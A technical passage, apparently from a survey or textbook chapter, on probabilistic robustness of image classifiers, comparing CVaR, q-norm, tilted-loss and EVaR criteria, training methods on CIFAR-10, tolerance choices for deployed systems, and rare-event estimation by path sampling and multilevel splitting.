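CVaR training kept nearly all of the clean accuracy and made more images robust to 99% of the noise than any other method tested, but it was useless against an attack. The noise was bounded and weak, with a standard deviation of 0.018 per pixel, so the experiment provides little evidence about large Gaussian perturbations.

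The lead over noise augmentation looks suspicious, because the baseline may have been poorly tuned. In this experiment, augmentation brought no benefit even on the noise the network had trained on, whereas Wang, Webb and Rainforth gained three points from it under similar noise. Sampling error can also make an image appear to meet the 1% tolerance when it doesn't. Robey and colleagues used 100 draws per image to measure average accuracy under noise. With that many draws, an image with a true failure rate of 2% has a 40% chance of showing at most one failure.

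The ranking also depends on how errors on noise-free images are counted, because CVaR training makes far fewer of them than adversarial training. Dividing each method's score by its clean accuracy gives roughly the share of correctly classified images that are robust, which is 97.6% for adversarial training and 94.4% for CVaR training.

### Which training methods do best

Zhang and colleagues count only correctly classified images in PRBench, and they criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including the others. They argue that an image a network consistently mislabels isn't robust in any useful sense. That is true, but the published formula compares each prediction with the correct label, so a consistently mislabelled image already counts as a failure and lowers the score.

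The two ways of counting produce different winners. The table shows PRBench results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again for 99% of uniform noise within about 8/255. The fourth column is the product of the second and third, so it counts clean errors as failures.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust share of correctly classified images | Robust share of all images | Accuracy under PGD attack | Seconds per epoch |
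|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Noise augmentation | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0.1% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 33.5% | 61 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 49.5% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 98.1% | 85.9% | 48.4% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 46.5% | 160 |

KL-PGD is a variant of adversarial training that searches for the perturbations that most change the network's output probabilities. AT-PR runs several attacks and trains on the error surrounded by the widest region of other errors, because removing wide regions should lower the failure probability most.

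Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness more than the methods designed for it, and they cautiously suggest that separate methods may not be needed in practice. The fourth column is the relevant one for someone who wants as few wrong answers as possible under this noise. Plain noise augmentation does best there, with a tenth of the computation of PGD training. CVaR training did worse than augmentation and took twice as long as PGD training, although Robey and colleagues had presented it as needing considerably less computation. Its 33.5% accuracy under PGD also overstates its robustness, since a different attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

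Adversarial training has the advantage when the noise is stronger than expected. Zhang and colleagues also tested noise four times as large as in training. With clean errors counted as failures, PGD training averaged 79.5% under uniform noise at that strength, against 66.4% for augmentation. Under Gaussian noise, PGD training scored 83.4% at scale 0.03, against 92.6% for Gaussian augmentation, and 76.7% at scale 0.12, against 65.8%. An engineer who knows the noise level well should probably train on it, and one who doesn't has a good reason to accept the drawbacks of adversarial training.

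Augmentation and CVaR training also generalise better than PGD training. At the smallest noise level, their average robustness was 4.8 and 3.9 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with a gap of 11.4 points for PGD training.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* tries to combine the two approaches, and it starts from a bound on the failure probability. If every error has a loss of at least $\ell_{\min}$, then errors alone contribute at least $p\,\ell_{\min}$ to the average loss, and so

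$$p \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P}[\ell]}{\ell_{\min}}.$$

The paper states the bound using the divergence between two distributions, but it reduces to this one. This form requires only a finite average loss, so it also holds for Gaussian noise over the whole space. The bound is very loose, though. Two-class cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ whenever the prediction is wrong, so the running example's average loss of 0.475 gives only $p \le 0.685$. Rescaling the weights and bias as before lowers the bound to 0.016 without changing any prediction.

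The training method generates adversarial examples by a noisy gradient search and gives less weight to those with the highest loss. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its success rate under noise at scale 0.2 was 80.6%, compared with 77.0% for PGD training, but its accuracy under a PGD attack was 32.5%, compared with 45.8%. It is unclear whether the weighting caused the improvement under noise. With the paper's example smoothing factor of 0.001, a loss of 10 lowers an image's weight by only 1%. Training a larger network on CIFAR-100 without this weighting did reduce its success rate by three points, but chance differences between training runs could explain much of that.

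### What the threshold leaves out

Bungert and colleagues found that the definition does not penalize a classifier for getting a clean input wrong if it classifies most of the input's noisy copies correctly. They illustrate this with a narrow spike of errors that reaches just far enough to include the data point. In high dimension, the region of errors can be much larger. In the running example, practically no noise lands within 5 of the clean image, so a classifier could mislabel everything within that distance, including the clean image, and still satisfy the definition with a tolerance of one in a trillion.

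Their repair counts an input as a failure if the classifier either mislabels the clean version or fails more often than the tolerance allows under noise. Whether the clean version matters depends on the application. A camera's noise is always present, so its classifier never receives the clean image, but a radio link corrupts some pictures and delivers others intact. But if better light halved the camera's noise to $\sigma = 0.05$, the typical perturbation would have length 2.8, and that classifier would go from almost never failing to almost always failing. Testing at several noise levels or checking the clean images would expose this.

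A more theoretical objection is that a best classifier may not exist. Bungert and colleagues consider two data points of different classes whose discs of noise overlap. Each point stays within the accepted failure rate if about half of the overlap is misclassified, but not if all of it is. A classifier can satisfy both limits by dividing the overlap into alternating stripes, and finer stripes work equally well. In the limit the stripes blur into an even mixture of the two classes, which isn't a classifier. So a sequence of equally good classifiers need not converge to a good one, and the usual proof that an optimum exists fails. Bungert and colleagues could prove existence for gradual losses such as $\min(p/\rho,\,1)$. With the hard threshold, they could prove it only for classifiers that output a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, but these include suitable families of neural networks,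 so the objection matters little for practical training.

The tolerance also does not reflect how severe the failures are. Suppose two steering controllers keep their error below 10 centimetres on 99.95% of draws. On the remaining 0.05%, one is off by 20 centimetres and the other by 20 metres. With $\rho = 0.1\%$, both can have the same quantile, so training on the quantile would not favour the first. An engineer can set a separate, stricter tolerance for large errors, which works well when there are only a few clear levels of harm. Otherwise the criterion has to account for the size of the losses beyond the quantile, as CVaR does.

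A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how far an input's failure rate is from the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1%, an input that fails on 0.11% of draws counts the same as one that always fails. Publishing the distribution of $p(x)$ over the inputs avoids this and lets readers apply their own tolerance.

### Choosing the tolerance from the number of uses

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes a million in just over nine hours, so a tolerance of one failure in a million allows, on average, one failure in that time. If the noise is independent from one use to the next, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses is $1-(1-p)^n$, the same as for the adversary with $n$ draws. In the running example, a camera filming the same scene would reach 10 million draws, and a 94% chance of at least one failure, in less than four days.

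To keep the chance of any failure in $n$ uses below $q$, $p$ must be below $1-(1-q)^{1/n}$, which is close to $q/n$ when $q$ is small. The following table applies this to the camera with $q = 1\%$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. For the push toward the boundary, the last column uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom instead of a Gaussian, scaled to the same standard deviation.

| Continuous operation | Frames | Largest acceptable $p$ | Margin needed, Gaussian | Margin needed, Student's t |
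|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 108,000 | $9.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.52 | 13 |
| 1 day | 2.6 million | $3.9 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.58 | 38 |
| 1 year | 950 million | $1.1 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.67 | 270 |
| 10 years | 9.5 billion | $1.1 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.70 | 580 |

Under Gaussian noise, going from one failure an hour to one every ten years requires only a third more margin. Under the heavy-tailed noise, it requires a margin about 45 times as large, and the margins are far too large for images whose pixels run from 0 to 1. Nobody can tell the two distributions apart at a level of $10^{-12}$ from a few thousand measurements of a sensor, so a tolerance this small is only as credible as the physical reasons for believing in the assumed tail.

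The unit of the tolerated failure rate has to match the system. Zhao separates systems that act on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, from those that run continuously, such as flight control. Failure is measured as a probability per demand for the first kind and as a number of failures per hour for the second. In the running example, one error every 32 hours is about 0.03 failures per hour, which few safety engineers would accept.

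Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, so a wrong label does not necessarily cause an accident. If a car brakes only after three consecutive frames show an obstacle, independent noise would have to cause three misclassifications in a row to produce a false stop. In the running example, the probability of this is about $2 \times 10^{-20}$ for any given three frames. The same rule would make missed obstacles more likely, because one bad frame could delay the braking. The acceptable rate of each type of error therefore depends on how the rest of the system responds to it.

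### Noise that persists and attackers who try again

All these calculations assume fresh noise on every use, but real noise often persists. Suppose the noise in the running example stays the same for a second at a time. Ten million frames then contain only about 333,000 independent draws, and the chance of any failure drops from 94% to 9%. The average number of wrong frames doesn't change, because failures now arrive in runs of 30. Persistent noise is much worse for the braking rule, since three consecutive frames no longer provide any real protection.

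In the extreme case, each camera has its own fixed pattern of noise. A given camera then has a $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ chance of failing on the scene, but if it fails, it fails on every frame. A manufacturer that sells 10 million cameras should expect about three never to recognise the scene correctly.

The simple rule $p \le q/n$ is safe in all these cases because the chance that at least one of $n$ events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, however they depend on one another. Dependence can make the rule far stricter than necessary.

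Raman and colleagues describe a "lazy adversary" who chooses a distribution of perturbations and submits a single random draw from it. A model that fails on 1% of draws defeats this attacker 99% of the time. But an attacker may be able to draw again, and the chance of at least one success rises to 63% with 100 independent attempts and 99.3% with 500. A service that limits each user to $n$ attempts can keep this chance to at most $q$ by setting its tolerance to $q/n$, provided the limit covers all the accounts that one person might open.

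Limiting attempts doesn't help if the attacker has a copy of the model and controls the perturbation exactly, because they can test millions of draws in private and submit only one that works. An attacker with some knowledge of the model doesn't need random draws at all, as the 0.71% accuracy of CVaR training under attack shows.

### Disturbances that accumulate

In a control system, a disturbance affects more than one decision, because it changes the state from which the next step begins. Let $s_t$ be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose that

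$$s_{t+1} = a\,s_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 and $a$ is the share of the deviation that the controller leaves uncorrected. The vehicle is safe as long as $|s_t| \le 0.5$.

If the controller removes the whole deviation at every step, $a = 0$ and the vehicle leaves the safe zone with probability $2\,\Phi(-5) = 5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per step. If it removes only a tenth, $a = 0.9$ and the effects of earlier disturbances add up. The standard deviation of $s_t$ settles at $0.1/\sqrt{1-0.9^2} = 0.23$, and the vehicle spends 2.9% of its time outside the zone. A single disturbance looks equally harmless in both systems, so a tolerance per disturbance would not distinguish them.

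No controller can keep the vehicle safe forever. The disturbance arrives after the controller has acted, and even when the vehicle is in the exact centre of the lane, the disturbance pushes it out with probability $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$. The probability of staying inside for $n$ steps is therefore at most $(1 - 5.7 \times 10^{-7})^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. For 10 million steps, this bound is about 0.3%.

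A requirement for such a system has to state a time horizon and the accepted chance of failure. For a 99% chance of lasting 10 million steps, the perfect controller needs a safe zone that extends 0.61 to each side. A safe zone that extends 1.40 to each side is enough for the slower controller if it starts from the centre.

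## Weighting rare failures by their severity

Three criteria account for how large the loss is beyond a quantile, and each has a parameter that moves it from the average toward the worst case. Let $L = \ell(h(x+\delta), y)$ be the loss at a random perturbation $\delta$, and assume $L \ge 0$.

The $q$-norm, which Rice and colleagues proposed as a scale between the two extremes, raises the loss to a power before averaging:

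$$\|L\|_q = \big(\mathbb{E}[L^q]\big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q = 1$ this is the average, and a higher $q$ gives large losses more weight. CVaR, the mean loss over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations, has the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L) = \inf_a \Big\{\, a + \tfrac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-a,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The best cutoff $a$ is the quantile that the loss exceeds on a share $\rho$ of draws. The exponential average has a parameter $t > 0$:

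$$\frac{1}{t}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tL}\big].$$

The tilted loss (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*) is known in finance and control as entropic risk. When the tilt parameter $t$ is small, it is close to the average loss plus $t/2$ times the variance.

All three can distinguish the two steering controllers that had the same quantile. Over the worst 0.1% of draws, the controller that is sometimes off by 20 centimetres has a CVaR of at most 15 centimetres, while the one that is sometimes off by 20 metres has a CVaR of at least 10 metres.

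### All three end at the essential supremum

Suppose the loss is at least $M$ with some probability $p > 0$. Counting only those draws gives two lower bounds:

$$\|L\|_q \ge M\,p^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{t}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tL}\big] \ge M + \frac{\ln p}{t}.$$

As $q$ and $t$ grow, both bounds tend to $M$, however small $p$ is, and CVaR is at least $M$ once $\rho \le p$. Since $M$ can be any level below the essential supremum, and none of the three criteria can exceed the essential supremum, all three tend to it as $q$ and $t$ grow and $\rho$ shrinks to 0. With Gaussian noise and the 0-1 loss, that limit is 1 for every useful classifier, so the criteria can distinguish between useful classifiers only at intermediate settings.

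### When the values are finite

The $q$-norm is finite when the average of $L^q$ is finite. CVaR is finite whenever the average loss is, because setting $a = 0$ in its formula shows that it is at most $\mathbb{E}[L]/\rho$. The exponential average is finite only if the average of $e^{tL}$ is finite, which is a much stronger condition.

Take the loss $\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is a single Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. For whole numbers $q$, the average of $\delta^{2q}$ is $\sigma^{2q}$ times the product $1 \cdot 3 \cdot 5 \cdots (2q-1)$. The $q$-norm is therefore $\sigma^2$ times 1, 1.73 and 7.6 at $q = 1$, 2 and 10. It is 74 times $\sigma^2$ at $q = 100$ and keeps growing roughly in proportion to $q$. The exponential average is

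$$-\frac{1}{2t}\ln\big(1 - 2t\sigma^2\big) \quad \text{for } t < \frac{1}{2\sigma^2},$$

and it is infinite from $t = 1/(2\sigma^2)$ onwards, where $e^{t\delta^2}$ grows at least as fast as the Gaussian density falls.

If we replace the Gaussian with the Student's t distribution used earlier, which has three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, the $x^{-3}$ tail makes the average of $\delta^{2q}$ finite only for $q < 1.5$. All values in the table are in units of $\sigma^2$.

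| Criterion for the loss $\delta^2$ | Gaussian noise | Student's t noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| $q$-norm, $q = 2$ | 1.73 | infinite |
| $q$-norm, $q = 10$ | 7.6 | infinite |
| 99.9% quantile | 10.8 | 56 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 12.7 | 169 |
| CVaR, worst one in a million | 25.9 | 16,900 |
| Exponential average, $t = 0.4/\sigma^2$ | 2.0 | infinite |
| Exponential average, $t = 0.5/\sigma^2$ | infinite | infinite |

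Of the three, only CVaR stays finite under both kinds of noise at every setting above its limit. It is also sensitive to the heavy tail, since at 0.1% it is only 17% above the quantile under Gaussian noise but three times the quantile under Student's t. It is harder to estimate from samples, though, because the loss has infinite variance under Student's t noise.

The exponential average can be small just before it becomes infinite. For the loss $\delta^2$, it is only 6.2 times $\sigma^2$ at $t = 0.499/\sigma^2$, but infinite at $t = 0.5/\sigma^2$. A small error in $\sigma$ can therefore matter a great deal. With $t = 40$, the average is 0.020 if $\sigma = 0.1$ and infinite if $\sigma = 0.125$. A fixed $t$ can also leave many predictors tied at infinity, which is what made the worst case useless. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $t = 1$, the exponential average of the squared error is infinite for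 every linear predictor whose weight vector is longer than about 7.1. An evaluator who works from samples won't notice, because any finite sample gives a finite estimate, which keeps growing as the sample does. Losses that grow only linearly, such as cross-entropy on a ReLU network, have a finite exponential average under Gaussian noise.

A negative $t$ instead shrinks the influence of large losses, and the exponential average then can't exceed the ordinary one. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, use negative values to estimate an ordinary average when losses are unbounded. If the average of $L^{1+\epsilon}$ is bounded for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, the estimate's error shrinks like $n^{-\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)}$ with $n$ training examples. For the squared loss under Student's t noise, that is slightly slower than $n^{-1/3}$,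 so reducing the error tenfold takes over a thousand times as much data. A criterion with negative $t$ can't measure how severe the worst losses are, because it damps them.

### With the 0-1 loss, only the failure probability matters

The 0-1 loss makes all failures equally severe. Since $1^q = 1$, the $q$-norm becomes $p^{1/q}$, where $p$ is the failure probability. CVaR becomes $\min(1,\, p/\rho)$, and the exponential average becomes $\frac{1}{t}\ln(1 + p(e^t - 1))$. All three are functions of $p$ alone, as the linear classifier of the running example shows at two noise levels:

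| Criterion with the 0-1 loss | $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\sigma = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability $p$ | 0.00000029 | 0.023 |
| $q$-norm, $q = 2$ | 0.00054 | 0.15 |
| $q$-norm, $q = 10$ | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| $q$-norm, $q = 100$ | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.000029 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst one in a million | 0.29 | 1 |
| Exponential average, $t = 10$ | 0.00063 | 0.62 |

At $q = 100$, a classifier that fails once in 3.5 million draws looks almost as bad as one that fails once in 44, so reporting $p$ itself is clearer.

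Rescaling changes the result when an evaluator averages over many inputs. With $q = 10$, an overall failure rate of 0.1% gives an average of 0.50 if every image fails on one draw in a thousand, but only 0.001 if one image in a thousand always fails, because no image can contribute more than 1. A model therefore scores better under these criteria when its failures are concentrated in a few inputs. Someone whose application often receives those inputs may well want the reverse.

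The loss has to measure actual harm to express severity, and cross-entropy measures harm poorly. In the running example at $\sigma = 0.1$, with the score again treated as log-odds, multiplying the score by ten changes no label but lowers the CVaR of the cross-entropy over the worst 1% of draws from 0.58 to 0.10.

Cross-entropy has one good use here, which is to bound the failure probability $p$. If its CVaR over the worst share $\rho$ of draws is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the smallest loss of a wrong answer with two classes, then $p$ must be below $\rho$. The unscaled classifier has a CVaR of 0.691 over the worst one in a million draws, which proves that $p$ is below one in a million. The same classifier's average loss proved only that $p \le 0.685$. CVaR follows from a formula here, but for a neural network it would have to be estimated from very rare draws.

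### Estimating a high q-norm

Plain sampling has the same difficulty with the $q$-norm. For the squared loss under Gaussian noise and $q = 10$, the draws that contribute most lie around $4.5\,\sigma$ from zero, and only about one draw in 130,000 lands that far out. Rice and colleagues instead use path sampling, which moves gradually from ordinary noise to noise weighted towards high losses.

Let $\mu$ be the density of the noise. For each exponent $s$ between 0 and $q$, they define a new density proportional to $L^s\mu$. At $s = 0$ this is the original noise, and as $s$ rises it concentrates on damaging perturbations. To be a probability density, it needs the normalising constant $z(s) = \mathbb{E}[L^s]$, and $z(0) = 1$. Differentiating gives

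$$\frac{d}{ds}\ln z(s) = \mathbb{E}_s[\ln L],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average under the density with exponent $s$. Integrating from 0 to $q$ and dividing by $q$ then gives the $q$-norm:

$$\ln \|L\|_q = \frac{1}{q}\int_0^q \mathbb{E}_s[\ln L]\,ds.$$

The right-hand side is an average of log losses, so the estimator is a geometric mean. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose $m$ evenly spaced exponents from 0 to $q$.
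2. Start from a random perturbation.
3. For each exponent in turn, move the perturbation so that it approximately follows the density for that exponent, and record the loss.
4. Multiply the $m$ losses and take the $m$-th root.

The third step uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that simulates a moving particle. The perturbation is the particle's position, and the algorithm gives the particle a random Gaussian momentum. The particle's potential energy is minus the logarithm of the density, so the force on it points toward higher losses and is stronger at higher exponents. The algorithm follows this motion for several small steps, computing the gradient of the loss at each one. It accepts the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{-\Delta H})$, where $\Delta H$ is the change in total energy, and otherwise keeps the old position. Exact motion would conserve energy, so this test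 corrects for the finite step size. If a pixel crosses the noise limit, the algorithm reflects it back inside and reverses its momentum.

Rice and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-10 networks with uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel. The table shows average cross-entropy values:

| Training | $q = 1$ | $q = 10$ | $q = 100$ | $q = 1{,}000$ | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
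| Noise augmentation | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The ranking changes with $q$. Noise augmentation is best at $q = 1$ and $q = 10$, but adversarial training is best by a wide margin at $q = 100$. Adversarial training is worst at $q = 1$, which a report containing only attack results would not show.

For the ordinary network at $q = 1{,}000$, plain sampling with 500 draws gave an estimate of 1.216. That is within 1% of the average over images of the largest loss among the 500 draws, since $500^{1/1000}$ is 1.006. Path sampling used 50 perturbations with 10 small steps each, about the same number of network evaluations, and gave 4.991. Rice and colleagues treat the higher estimate as more accurate. This is reasonable for plain sampling, which almost always misses the damaging region at high $q$ and so gives too low an estimate.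 Path sampling could in principle err in either direction, so 4.991 is less certain than its three decimals suggest.

Even $q = 1{,}000$ is far from the attack, largely because a value of $q$ that is extreme in one dimension can be mild in thousands of dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a cube with sides 80% as long as those of the full noise cube contains only about $10^{-298}$ of the noise. If the loss is $M$ throughout that smaller cube, the $q$-norm is guaranteed to be at least $0.5\,M$ at $q = 1{,}000$, but only $0.001\,M$ at $q = 100$.

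A second experiment fits this explanation. Rice and colleagues replaced pixel noise with random flips, rotations, scaling and crops, which have only a handful of parameters. The loss isn't differentiable in these parameters, so they used a random walk instead of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. At $q = 1{,}000$, the ordinary network's value was 4.889, or 87% of the highest loss the search found. For pixel noise, the value was 28% of the attack's loss. Plain sampling gave 3.865, which was also much closer to the highest loss than it had been for pixel noise.

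Training on the $q$-norm was less successful. On MNIST at $q = 1{,}000$, networks trained with path sampling had a $q$-norm of 0.684, compared with 1.268 for plain sampling with the same amount of computation. An ordinary adversarially trained network did better than both, at 0.187, although it was not trained on the $q$-norm. At $q = 10$, path sampling did worse than plain sampling, with a $q$-norm of 0.075 against 0.058. On CIFAR-10, the number of samples needed made such training difficult.

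All these perturbations were bounded. Rice and colleagues wrote that for Gaussian noise, an intermediate $q$ would test a model more severely than random draws without letting extremely rare events dominate the result, but didn't test this. Their claim holds only for modest $q$. If the loss grows in proportion to the push along one direction, the pushes that contribute most are around $\sqrt{q}\,\sigma$. At $q = 10$, this is 3.2 standard deviations, which about one draw in 1,300 exceeds. At $q = 1{,}000$, it is 32 standard deviations, which a draw exceeds with a probability of about $10^{-219}$.

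### What q and t mean

Robey and colleagues object that $q$ and $t$ are hard to choose because neither has a clear relationship to a model's robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the objection. Unlike a share such as $\rho = 1\%$, a value such as $q = 100$ has no obvious meaning.

Another problem with $t$ is that it depends on the units of the loss. If an engineer records a steering error in centimetres instead of metres, $t$ must be a hundred times smaller to keep the criterion equivalent. CVaR scales with the loss, a property called positive homogeneity. *RASR* (2022), which uses these measures for planning under uncertainty, lists this property for CVaR but not for the exponential average.

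Both parameters can nevertheless be translated into shares of perturbations. For any share $\rho$, the loss reaches $\rho^{-1/q}\,\|L\|_q$ on at most that share of draws. This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its average. Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, give a result that implies something stronger, namely that the same expression is an upper bound on CVaR:

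$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho(L) \le \rho^{-1/q}\,\|L\|_q.$$

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the value of 0.841 at $q = 10$ implies that the average CVaR over the worst 1% of perturbations is at most 1.33. The value of 2.718 at $q = 100$ implies a bound of 3.12 for the worst one in a million. If the path sampling estimates are too low, so are these bounds. Readers who find $q = 100$ hard to interpret can use these figures instead.

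For the exponential average, the corresponding result is Chernoff's inequality, which is Markov's inequality applied to $e^{tL}$. The loss reaches the exponential average plus $\ln(1/\rho)/t$ on at most a share $\rho$ of draws. Each $t$ gives a valid bound, so one can fix $\rho$ and choose whichever $t$ gives the lowest. The result is the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012 and *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) derives in this way:

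$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\rho(L) = \inf_{t>0}\ \frac{1}{t}\Big(\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tL}\big] + \ln\frac{1}{\rho}\Big).$$

EVaR removes the need to choose $t$ and, like CVaR, scales with the loss. It also equals the worst average loss over a set of distributions close to the noise. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) notes that EVaR is never below CVaR, which is never below the quantile, and that EVaR tends to the essential supremum as $\rho$ goes to zero. For the squared loss under Gaussian noise, EVaR is $12.8\,\sigma^2$ at $\rho = 1\%$, $17.7\,\sigma^2$ at 0.1% and $32.1\,\sigma^2$ at one in a million. It is finite at every positive $\rho$ because the minimisation only selects values of $t$ below $1/(2\sigma^2)$, where the average of $e^{t \cdot \text{loss}}$ is finite. Under Student's t noise, that average is infinite for every positive $t$, so EVaR is infinite.

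Pichler and Schlotter place CVaR and EVaR in one family of measures. Each member between them requires some power of the loss to have a finite average. Members past EVaR, toward the essential supremum, are finite only if the loss is bounded. EVaR is therefore the most cautious measure in the family that can be finite for an unbounded loss.

EVaR is so cautious that it is a poor guide to rare failures. In the running example, with the 0-1 loss and $\rho = 1\%$, CVaR is 0.000029 but EVaR is 0.35, which is what CVaR would be if about a third of the worst 1% of draws were failures.

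Robey and colleagues also report that gradients of the exponential average become unstable at large $t$ when training neural networks. Li and colleagues proved something similar for simpler smooth models, where the maximum rate at which the gradient can change grows in proportion to $t$, so training needs smaller steps. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training took only two to three times as long as usual. However, they applied the exponential average across training examples, while Robey and colleagues were criticizing its use across random perturbations of each example.

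### Training on entropic value at risk

In *PRASS*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train networks to minimise EVaR. They argue that CVaR ignores everything outside the tail, while EVaR uses the whole distribution of losses. For each training image, their method samples perturbations from a Gaussian distribution, gives more weight to those with a higher loss, and shifts the distribution toward them. After a few such shifts, it updates the network to reduce EVaR under the shifted noise. The perturbations on CIFAR-10 stay within 8/255 per pixel, so this experiment doesn't test unbounded noise either.

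With a tolerance of 1%, PRASS made 87.0% of CIFAR-10 test images robust to random perturbations, compared with 78.7% for ordinary training and 78.3% for PGD adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 92.0%, slightly above that of ordinary training, and its accuracy under attack was 5.1%. With a tolerance of 10%, PRASS scored 90.5% and ordinary training 85.7%, while CVaR training (84.1%) and training with the exponential average (80.9%) both did worse than ordinary training.

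The weak result for CVaR casts doubt on that comparison. In Robey and colleagues' own test, with the same noise limit and the stricter tolerance of 1%, CVaR training gained 9.4 points over ordinary training, compared with 8.4 for PRASS. Together, the two sets of experiments provide little evidence that EVaR trains better networks than CVaR, though they differ in training details and possibly in the test noise.

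The PRASS paper also concludes that adversarial training doesn't improve probabilistic robustness. This contradicts PRBench, mostly because the two papers count errors on clean images differently. Dividing the 1% scores by clean accuracy gives 97.5% for adversarial training, 94.6% for PRASS and 85.9% for ordinary training. PRBench doesn't settle whether EVaR is better than CVaR, because it treats the two as one category and reports no separate results for EVaR.

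The paper also leaves unclear how cautious its trained objective was, because it divides by the tolerance $\gamma$ in some formulas for EVaR and by $1-\gamma$ in others. For the squared loss under Gaussian noise and $\gamma = 1\%$, dividing by $\gamma$ gives $12.8\,\sigma^2$, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives $1.2\,\sigma^2$, barely more than the average loss. The paper's guarantee for unseen data assumes that the loss never exceeds some cap $c$, but cross-entropy has no cap. Even with a cap, the bound on the error grows at least as fast as $e^{tc}$, which is about 22,000 for $t = 1$ and $c = 10$.

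The argument that EVaR uses the whole distribution holds only if the sample is large enough. If $\rho$ is the worst share of perturbations being measured, CVaR and EVaR both equal the largest loss in the sample whenever the sample size $n \le 1/\rho$. PRBench uses 20 perturbations per image for CVaR training, but a worst share of 1% requires more than 100 before either measure can differ from the sample maximum. A share of one in a million requires more than a million perturbations.

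## Measuring failure probabilities too small to sample

Any criterion with a small tolerance, whether it limits a failure rate or averages over a tail, depends on events that random sampling rarely produces. Physicists and reliability engineers have worked on this problem for decades, and several of their methods also apply to neural networks.

### What plain sampling costs

If a model fails on a random perturbation with probability $p$, the chance that it survives $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$, which drops to 5% at $np = 3$. Zero failures in $n$ draws therefore give an upper bound of about $3/n$ on $p$, with 95% confidence. To show that $p$ is below one in a million, an evaluator needs three million draws without a failure. The linear classifier of the running example does have a failure probability below one in a million, but it still has a 58% chance of failing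 at least once in three million draws, in which case the evaluator needs more draws.

Measuring $p$ is harder than bounding it. The number of failures in $n$ draws averages $np$ with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{np}$, so the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Getting that error down to 10% takes about 100 failures, or $100/p$ draws, which is about 350 million for the running example. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) needed about an hour for five million draws on an image classifier with two million parameters. At that speed, 350 million draws would take almost three days for a single image.

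Many researchers use plain sampling anyway. It appears in six of the 15 entries in Zhao's overview of estimators. Zhao also notes that no benchmark existed for comparing the estimators.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting, which Kahn and Harris introduced in 1951 to study particle transmission, breaks one rare event into several common ones. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. They first need a score that shows how close a perturbation comes to causing an error:

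$$s(\delta) = \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta),$$

where $f_j$ is the network's output for class $j$ and $y$ is the label it gives the clean input. The score is negative while the label holds and positive once another class has taken over. With rising thresholds $c_1 < c_2 < \dots < c_K = 0$, and $c_0 = -\infty$, the failure probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big(s(\delta) \ge c_k \,\big|\, s(\delta) \ge c_{k-1}\big).$$

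The algorithm chooses the thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw $N$ perturbations from the noise distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the threshold at the score that the best 10% reach, or at 0 if that is lower.
3. Record the share that reaches the threshold and discard the rest.
4. Copy random survivors until there are $N$ perturbations again.
5. Move each copy through many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold.
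6. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold is 0, then multiply the recorded shares.

In the running example, the first six thresholds correspond to pushes of about 0.13, 0.23, 0.31, 0.37, 0.43 and 0.48 toward the boundary. Of the perturbations that pass the sixth threshold, 29% also pass 0.5, so the failure probability is $0.1^6 \times 0.29 = 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$.

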